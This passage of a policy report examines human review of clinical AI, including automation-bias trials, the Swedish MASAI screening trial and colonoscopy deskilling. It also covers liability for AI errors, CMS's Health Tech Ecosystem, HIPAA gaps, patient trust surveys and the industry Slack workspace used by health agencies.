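Some errors matter more than others, so counting them isn't enough. In the last row, the reviewer prevents 6 errors and adds 20. If the 6 were renewals of a blood thinner for patients who were bleeding, and the 20 were one-day delays in getting allergy pills, the review was clearly worth it. The calculation should also include the harm from delay, which affects everyone who waits, including patients whose decisions the reviewer doesn't change.

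A reviewer can catch more of an AI system's errors if they have information the system lacks. If 6 of 10 errors involve something that isn't in the file, a physician who only reads the file can catch at most 4. A physician who also phones the patient, or looks at a blood test the AI couldn't see, might catch most of the 10.

The reviewer also needs time to use that information. At two minutes each, 1,000 renewals take about 33 hours. If a company gives its physicians ten seconds per renewal, they will finish in under three hours but can do little more than click "approve". Even without time pressure, it is hard to stay alert when only 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong.

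A company can measure *c* and *w* with the test suggested earlier for dosing tools, by hiding known errors among the physicians' real cases and counting both kinds of mistake the physicians make. Utah could have required this test in Doctronic's first phase, when reviewers were already looking at every renewal. The results would have shown whether a 91% agreement rate reflected a good AI or inattentive reviewers.

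### Do clinicians catch AI's mistakes?

Clinicians who review an AI system's output often don't catch its mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

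Language models can have the same effect. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half got only correct advice and scored about 85%. The others got advice with errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%. Errors were more frequent than they would be with a good product, so the trial shows that trained physicians can be misled but doesn't show how often this will happen.

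Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave 50 physicians difficult written cases in 2024. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, not significantly higher than the 74% scored by those with only the usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a second Stanford trial, published as a preprint in 2025, 70 clinicians used a version designed for collaboration. They scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary references and 90% for the AI alone. The better design helped the clinicians, but there was still no sign that they improved on the AI.

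These two trials support Adams, but they didn't test the advantage that Ehrenfeld described. The researchers put every relevant fact into the written case, so the physicians couldn't notice anything about the patient that the AI hadn't been given. Models have improved greatly since then, which strengthens the case against having clinicians review an AI's reasoning from the same file, but a better model doesn't supply facts that the file is missing.

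Broader evidence fits the formula. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

In the Penda Health study in Kenya, where clinicians with AI support made fewer errors, the software reviewed the clinician's work instead. The clinician examined the patient and made the decisions, and the software interrupted only if it detected a possible problem. This makes good use of both, because the clinician can see and hear the patient, while the software can keep checking without tiring. Clinicians ignored many of the serious alerts at first and responded to more of them after Penda coached its staff. This arrangement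 doesn't save any clinician time, so it won't produce the savings that CMS hopes for.

### When less review works better

The best evidence for reducing review comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

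With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. False alarms hardly changed, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, and reported in The Lancet in 2026 that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results show that radiologists didn't miss noticeably more dangerous cancers when they did fewer readings.

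The trial supports Adams's view that some review wastes effort. AI replaced the second reader for most women, but at least one radiologist looked at every image, so the trial doesn't show that AI can read mammograms alone.

For some patients, however, waiting for a specialist means getting no care. In a study published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes, who need regular checks for eye damage, to either an AI eye exam during their normal clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. No doctor interpreted the photographs in the AI exam. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the others. If the AI caught 85% of eye disease and a specialist caught all of it, the AI would still find almost four times as much, because few of the referred patients had been examined.

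The eye exam suits autonomous AI particularly well because the photograph contains all the information the system needs, the question is narrow, and a patient with a positive result sees a specialist before any treatment starts. Prescription renewals also involve a narrow question, but important facts may be missing, and the patient takes the drug without anyone checking the decision first.

### Can clinicians lose the skill to review?

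A reviewer has to be skilled enough at the task to recognise a mistake, and relying on AI may weaken that skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible growths, some of which could become cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before the centres introduced it with those done without AI afterwards.

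Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points is large, and each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025, was not a randomised trial. Patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months on either side of the change is also a short time to lose a skill, so some of the fall may come from less careful looking rather than lost ability. Either would concern anyone who relies on clinicians as a backup.

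Hospitals could guard against this by having clinicians do some cases without AI and tracking their results, but those patients would go without whatever benefit the AI provides. The practice makes more sense for tasks that clinicians may have to take over suddenly, as in an emergency or when the software fails, than for tasks they will never have to do alone again.

### Who is liable when the AI is wrong?

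A clinician who reviews each AI decision usually bears the legal risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, says health care providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). In an Alabama case about a patient's death, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). A company can therefore use clinician review to protect itself as well as the patient.

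Legal liability also affects how doctors review AI output. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed in the brain. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. In a case about a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI was wrong (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

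A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI even when it seems mistaken, and to order another scan to be safe. That weakens the independent judgment that review is supposed to provide. Telling juries the AI's error rate is a simple partial remedy, but it only works if developers publish that rate.

Responsibility is less clear when a clinician reviews only exceptions. The clinician is responsible for the cases that reach them, but it would be hard to call a doctor negligent over a case they never saw. The patient might have a claim against the hospital for choosing or monitoring the system badly, or against the developer for a defective product. There are few precedents, and proving that a complex model was defective could be expensive. The same problem arises with audits, except that a company that found a pattern of errors and did nothing would find it much harder to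 defend itself.

Utah has tried to make sure someone is always responsible. A licensed physician's name is on every renewal, even if that physician never looked at it. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money. They can't broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use, and patients can sue as usual.

The named physician's position is odd, though. Utah's FAQ says the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But in the original Doctronic agreement, the state promised not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician who relies on the AI and serves only as the named prescriber. A patient could therefore sue that physician for malpractice, while the licensing division would take no action for the same conduct. The insurance probably matters more to an injured patient, but Utah shouldn't describe merely being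 the named prescriber as medical oversight.

In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. An earlier AMA brief divided duties among physicians, developers and health organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also objects to contracts in which vendors pass their legal costs on to customers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

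The AMA's underlying principle is that liability should fall on whoever can best understand and prevent the risk. This is reasonable, and it means that who is liable depends on the arrangement. A doctor who has the patient in the room and ignores an obvious tremor should be liable, whatever the AI recommended. If the AI used an outdated blood test that the doctor could not check, the developer or the hospital was better placed to prevent the mistake.

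The AMA gains from this proposal. A broad liability shield would give doctors less reason to check the AI carefully, and patients might lose the one defendant they can realistically sue before courts have settled how to sue the others. Lawmakers could avoid the second problem by shielding doctors only when the product's maker is insured and has accepted liability for its errors.

Hospitals and AI developers are already arguing in contract negotiations over who will control AI agents and be responsible for what they do. Anderson described "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies. He thinks Doctronic's malpractice insurance may be a sign that technology companies will accept some of the responsibility. Bettelheim points out that CMS's plans to pay for more AI could make the question more pressing. Medicare could pay for autonomous AI only if the company is insured for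 the harm it causes. Insurers would then have to estimate how often each product fails, and a company that couldn't find affordable insurance would have trouble claiming that its product no longer needed a doctor's review.

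## What patient data and public trust does the agenda need?

Doctronic's renewal system in Utah depends heavily on what patients tell it, and a patient may not know the most important fact. For example, a hypothetical 74-year-old man with heart failure asks an AI system to renew his spironolactone. The drug helps his heart but can raise his potassium to a dangerous level. His medical history is split across three computer systems that don't exchange data.

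| Where the record is | What it contains | What an AI system with only this record might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Monthly refills of spironolactone | The renewal is routine |
| Laboratory | A potassium level of 5.8 last week, above the normal range | Something is raising his potassium |
| Hospital | A note from three weeks ago telling him to stop the drug | He no longer takes it |

Only the three records together show that he is still taking a drug the hospital told him to stop, and that it may be harming him. Doctronic's search for newer prescriptions might not help, because a hospital doesn't write a new prescription when it stops a drug. A more capable model wouldn't help much either if it had only the pharmacy record, but a simple program with all three records could catch the problem.

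Amy Gleason, who leads CMS's Office of Health Technology and Products, often describes her daughter's case. Her daughter has a rare autoimmune disease and sees 12 doctors in six health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *'Faster is better' for AI, HHS' Jim O'Neill says*. In an interview with Surescripts, Gleason said her daughter has 51 patient portals, the websites where providers post records. Gleason blames scattered data for a 15-month delay in the diagnosis.

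Verma (2026) writes in *America digitized healthcare. Now it's time to connect it* that nearly every US hospital already has an electronic record system, and argues that these systems now need to be connected. Seema Verma ran CMS in the first Trump administration and now works for Oracle, which sells such systems.

### How the Health Tech Ecosystem moves records

CMS launched the Health Tech Ecosystem at the White House in July 2025 with about 60 companies. It is a set of voluntary pledges, not a central database. Data networks promise to carry requests for patient records. Providers, insurers and the makers of record systems promise to answer those requests, and app makers promise to give patients useful ways to use the records.

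CMS's *Interoperability Framework* sets out the technical criteria. The common format, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), presents a laboratory result as a labelled item with a standard code for the test, so software can match potassium results from two laboratories. Doctors' notes and scanned pages are sent as attachments.

For the man with heart failure, it should work like this:

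1. He proves his identity once, through a service such as ID.me or CLEAR.
2. He picks an app and presses a button to request his records.
3. The app sends the request through a network and states its purpose.
4. A record locator finds the organisations that hold his records.
5. Those organisations send the records without making him log in to their portals.
6. At his next appointment, he shows a QR code instead of filling in a form.

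The record locator is important for AI because, without it, a program can't distinguish a missing hospital note from no hospital stay. If the locator lists a hospital that hasn't replied, the app can warn the man that his record is incomplete.

App makers can pledge to replace paper forms, to help people manage diabetes and obesity, or to offer an AI assistant that draws on the patient's records. CMS's *Health Tech Ecosystem Categories* requires an assistant to label AI-generated answers, separate education from clinical guidance and direct people to a health professional when necessary. The criteria set no minimum accuracy, which leaves accuracy to the FDA, and only if the assistant counts as a medical device.

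### What was working by late 2026

The ecosystem had more than 450 participants by December 2025 and more than 800 by July 2026. Joining requires little more than filling out a form, so these numbers are better evidence of interest than of records being exchanged.

| Pledge | Progress during 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patients get their records through any app after one identity check | In July the administration said 60% of Americans could use an app of their choice |
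| Networks exchange data in FHIR by 4 July | The criteria took effect, and networks attest to their own compliance |
| A QR code replaces the clipboard | CMS showed working tools in April and July |
| Medicare recommends vetted apps | The Medicare App Library listed about two dozen in October |

The 60% figure, from Nextgov's *HHS continues health tech initiative with 7 new industry pledges* (2026), measures how many people could use such an app, not how many have used one or received all their records. If the man's app found his pharmacy and laboratory records but missed the hospital note, he would presumably still count as having access. In January, Gleason acknowledged that the networks weren't "quite all there yet" and that early users might not get all their records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS wants to speed up tech innovation and AI for patients* (2026).

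Use seems to be growing. Centauri (2026), a health data company, reports that patients' document retrievals on the MedAllies network rose eightfold between January and April, though the increase may still be small if it started from a low base. At the initiative's first anniversary celebration in July, CMS officials said that many commitments were still in "early implementation", according to Health IT Answers' *One Year Anniversary of CMS Health Tech Ecosystem Initiative* (2026).

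### Pledges or rules?

"We can't regulate our way to success here," Gleason told Surescripts. She said that 20 years of regulation and $30 billion in incentive payments had produced some successes, but that most data still doesn't move as it should. In her view, committees write a specification and test it on made-up patients, and companies discover its faults only after they build it. She wants companies to try things with real patients and fix what breaks, and regulators to later require what has worked.

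Her best argument is that a pledge can produce results faster than a rule. Thomas Keane, the national coordinator for health information technology, said a rule takes about 18 months to write and typically another two years to put into practice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026). At that pace, a rule begun in December 2026 would take effect around the middle of 2030. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic launched tools that connect patients' records to their chatbots in January 2026, less than six months after signing the pledge.

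One argument for binding rules is that a voluntary pledge doesn't cover the organisations that don't sign it. Suppose 90% of health systems take part and each patient's health systems are a random selection. A patient with records in three systems has a 73% chance that all three take part. For someone like Gleason's daughter, with records in six, the chance falls to 53%. The patients with the most complicated illnesses, who most need complete records, are the most likely to have a gap. Some health systems may also stay out because they prefer to make it hard for patients to leave, and a voluntary pledge has the least effect on them.

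Enforcement is also weaker in the CMS networks than in TEFCA, the government-backed exchange. CMS reviews a network's compliance only if it suspects a problem. TEFCA has detailed requirements for joining, oversight and enforcement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *TEFCA vs. CMS-aligned networks for interoperability*. Officials say the CMS networks test ideas that TEFCA can later spread to everyone.

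Binding law already backs the pledges. Federal law prohibits "information blocking", which means improperly interfering with access to electronic health data. Makers of record systems risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and providers can lose Medicare money. By March 2026 the government had received more than 1,500 complaints, and Keane's office had sent notices to some companies. The same office has proposed dropping 34 of the 60 requirements for certifying record systems, arguing that most of the current requirements hold developers back.

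CMS also uses financial incentives. Gleason told Fierce Healthcare that the agency had planned them from the beginning and that the ecosystem was a "precursor" to ACCESS, whose participants must connect to a data network. This requirement will bring in companies that want ACCESS payments, but not hospitals uninterested in them.

Moving first makes sense for technical design and less sense for privacy. If a QR code fails at the front desk, the patient can fill in a form and an engineer can fix the fault, but nobody can take back a medical record once a company has sold it.

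### Where health privacy law stops

The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996), applies to insurers, most providers and companies that handle records on their behalf. It limits how they use and disclose patients' health information, and requires them to protect it and report breaches.

Whether HIPAA covers a health record depends on who holds it. The law covers the man's potassium result while it is with his hospital, his laboratory or his insurer. It also covers an app that the hospital hires a company to run. But if he sends the result to a chatbot he chose himself, HIPAA generally doesn't apply to the chatbot's maker. CMS's pledge reflects this by requiring apps to follow HIPAA only when a provider, an insurer or one of their contractors supplies them.

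Other laws cover some of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead users, and some health apps must tell people about breaches. In 2023 the drug discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google for advertising. A few states, including Washington, have their own health data laws. But the FTC usually steps in after the data has been disclosed, and a company with vague enough terms may not have broken any promise.

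CMS screens the apps it recommends. To enter the Medicare App Library, a company must use an approved identity service and pass an outside evaluation by either the Digital Medicine Society or the CARIN Alliance, which has a code of conduct for health apps. CMS then reviews the company's data sources and terms, and a basic security checklist. These conditions are useful, partly because the FTC can hold a company to a code it has publicly adopted.

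However, under CMS's framework, apps need no "special status" to request records over the networks, so a patient can connect an app that has never been through this screening. The framework requires networks to log who requested data, when and why. The patient could see from the log that the app had collected the hospital note, but not what the company did with it afterwards.

The rules are stricter under ACCESS. Sutton and Shiff point out that participants are Medicare providers and must meet HIPAA's privacy and security requirements. A company that treats ACCESS patients and also sells a consumer app could hold blood pressure readings under two sets of rules, and few of its users would know which applied to them.

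Gleason complains that people misinterpret HIPAA and use it as an excuse to refuse requests. She has a point, because HIPAA gives patients a right to their own records. Enforcing that right is the answer when a hospital wrongly withholds a record, and enforcement doesn't require leaving the record unprotected once it arrives. Congress could apply HIPAA-style limits to any company that collects medical records through these networks. Until then, CMS could at least require a plain warning on the screen where the patient presses the button.

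### An AI agent for every Medicare member

At a health technology conference in Las Vegas in March 2026, Mehmet Oz asked why CMS couldn't start introducing an AI agent for every person in Medicare by the end of the year. He said it might not be ready by then but should "for sure" be available by the end of this administration, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption* (2026). He argued that if AI can advise people on a mortgage, it can help them choose a doctor or a private Medicare plan. He also hopes AI will extend care to rural areas where doctors don't want to live.

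Oz didn't say who would build the agent. Gleason had said in 2025 that patient apps should come from the private sector, because government can't move quickly enough to make competitive ones. The closest thing so far is the App Library, which accepts AI assistants from private companies. An agent for everyone would probably mean a choice of commercial products that Medicare recommends.

Oz's own example could create a conflict of interest. Insurers pay brokers a commission for signing people up for private plans, and an AI agent paid the same way would have the same conflict. A bad choice can also be hard to undo, because in most states people who leave Original Medicare and later return can be refused supplementary cover because of their health. An agent that compares plans and explains the differences carries much less risk than one that enrols people itself.

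Oz sees public attitudes as the main obstacle. "Our biggest enemy, your biggest challenge, is nihilism," he told the conference. CMS had asked Medicare patients about AI and found that they didn't trust it, Nextgov reported. Oz said this was because nobody had shown them how it would improve their lives, so it looked like a tool for marketing to them or for solving hospitals' problems.

Published surveys confirm the distrust but suggest it is more selective than "nihilism" implies. Fierce Healthcare reported results from a KFF survey in autumn 2025 but did not give the sample size. Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt published a national survey in JAMA Network Open in 2025, based on answers collected in 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran another in April 2025.

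| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | Medicare members aged 65 and over | How much they trust AI to access medical records and give personalised information and advice | 8% a great deal, 23% a fair amount |
| Nong and Platt | 2,039 adults | Whether they trust their health system to use AI responsibly | 65.8% had low trust |
| Nong and Platt | The same adults | Whether they trust it to make sure an AI tool doesn't harm them | 57.7% had low trust |
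| Annenberg | 1,653 adults | How reliable AI-generated health information is | 63% somewhat or very reliable |
| Annenberg | The same adults | How comfortable they are with a provider using AI instead of experience alone | 49% not comfortable |

The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Within the Annenberg survey, though, many people who thought AI's health information was reliable must have been less keen on its use in decisions about their own care. Letting a program use their medical records or influence their treatment is a commitment, whereas they can read an answer without acting on it.

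Older people use health technology about as much as people in early middle age. In the KFF survey, 77% of people aged 65 and over had used a health app or website in the past year, compared with 76% of people aged 30 to 49. Older people's doubts are about AI and privacy. Half the public was worried about the privacy of health information managed by hospitals, and even more were worried about information managed by government, technology companies and insurers.

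Nong and Platt's results also count against Oz's remedy. People who knew more about AI were no more likely to trust their health system to use it well, but people who trusted the health system in general were. This was a single survey from 2023, when few patients had used such tools, so it can't show what would change anyone's mind. But it suggests that better explanations of AI will do little to reassure people who distrust the organisations using it. Some caution is also reasonable, because chatbots gave people little help in the Oxford trial.

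*The Health Tech Ecosystem* (2026), from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), argues that experience with these tools builds confidence, but that developers have to earn that confidence first, with help from independent evaluation. DiMe benefits if CMS agrees, because it awards a seal to products that pass its own evaluation. Even so, the surveys support this approach more than they support a publicity campaign.

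### The Slack workspace

On 9 October 2026, CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* (2026) carried a KFF Health News investigation into how CMS and technology companies work together. Since August 2025 they have shared a workspace on the messaging service Slack. The reporters reviewed thousands of messages, along with transcripts and recordings of meetings. According to the same story in The Gilmer Mirror's *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (2026), the workspace's members include the AI company Palantir, the tracker maker Oura and 8VC, an investment firm associated with a son of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

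Gleason mentioned the workspace publicly at the Las Vegas conference, and she told Surescripts that anyone can join, including patients and caregivers. Each working group has one leader from government and one from the private sector, and she said the private-sector leaders do most of the leading. This is a sensible way to agree on technical details such as what a QR code should contain.

The FDA's February listening session on chatbots for patients is harder to defend. A CMS adviser used the workspace to invite companies, and told them it was a chance to help the FDA "shape future guidance". Those invited included Microsoft, Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic, and representatives of at least 35 industry organisations attended. The FDA didn't list the session on its public calendar or invite the public.

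Legal experts told the reporters that the workspace resembles a federal advisory panel, which would have to operate in public view. Whether it counts as one probably depends on whether its members advise officials as a group or just coordinate their own products. John Whyte of the AMA criticised the products rather than the workspace, saying that some "just aren't ready for primetime" and that too little is known about how they work and use people's information.

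CMS declined to answer several of the reporters' questions, including whether the workspace was legal. In a written statement, Gleason called the ecosystem "an open, voluntary technical collaboration" and said CMS would keep working with patients, providers and others. The FDA didn't respond.

The FDA asked for public comment on generative AI in August, which gave other people a say before any rule exists. But the companies had their say in a session six months earlier, when the agency may still have been deciding what to ask. The reporting doesn't show that the session changed the discussion paper.

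The companies also have money at stake in the ecosystem. The Gilmer Mirror's text says HHS staff promised them that the App Library would bring in new users. Some of the working groups work on how to decide which patient apps are safe and trustworthy, so companies help write standards that could later bring them customers. CMS could publish the groups' membership and minutes, and the FDA could announce its listening sessions in advance, without slowing the engineers much. Both agencies could also invite patient organisations by name, since few patients are likely to find a Slack workspace on their own.
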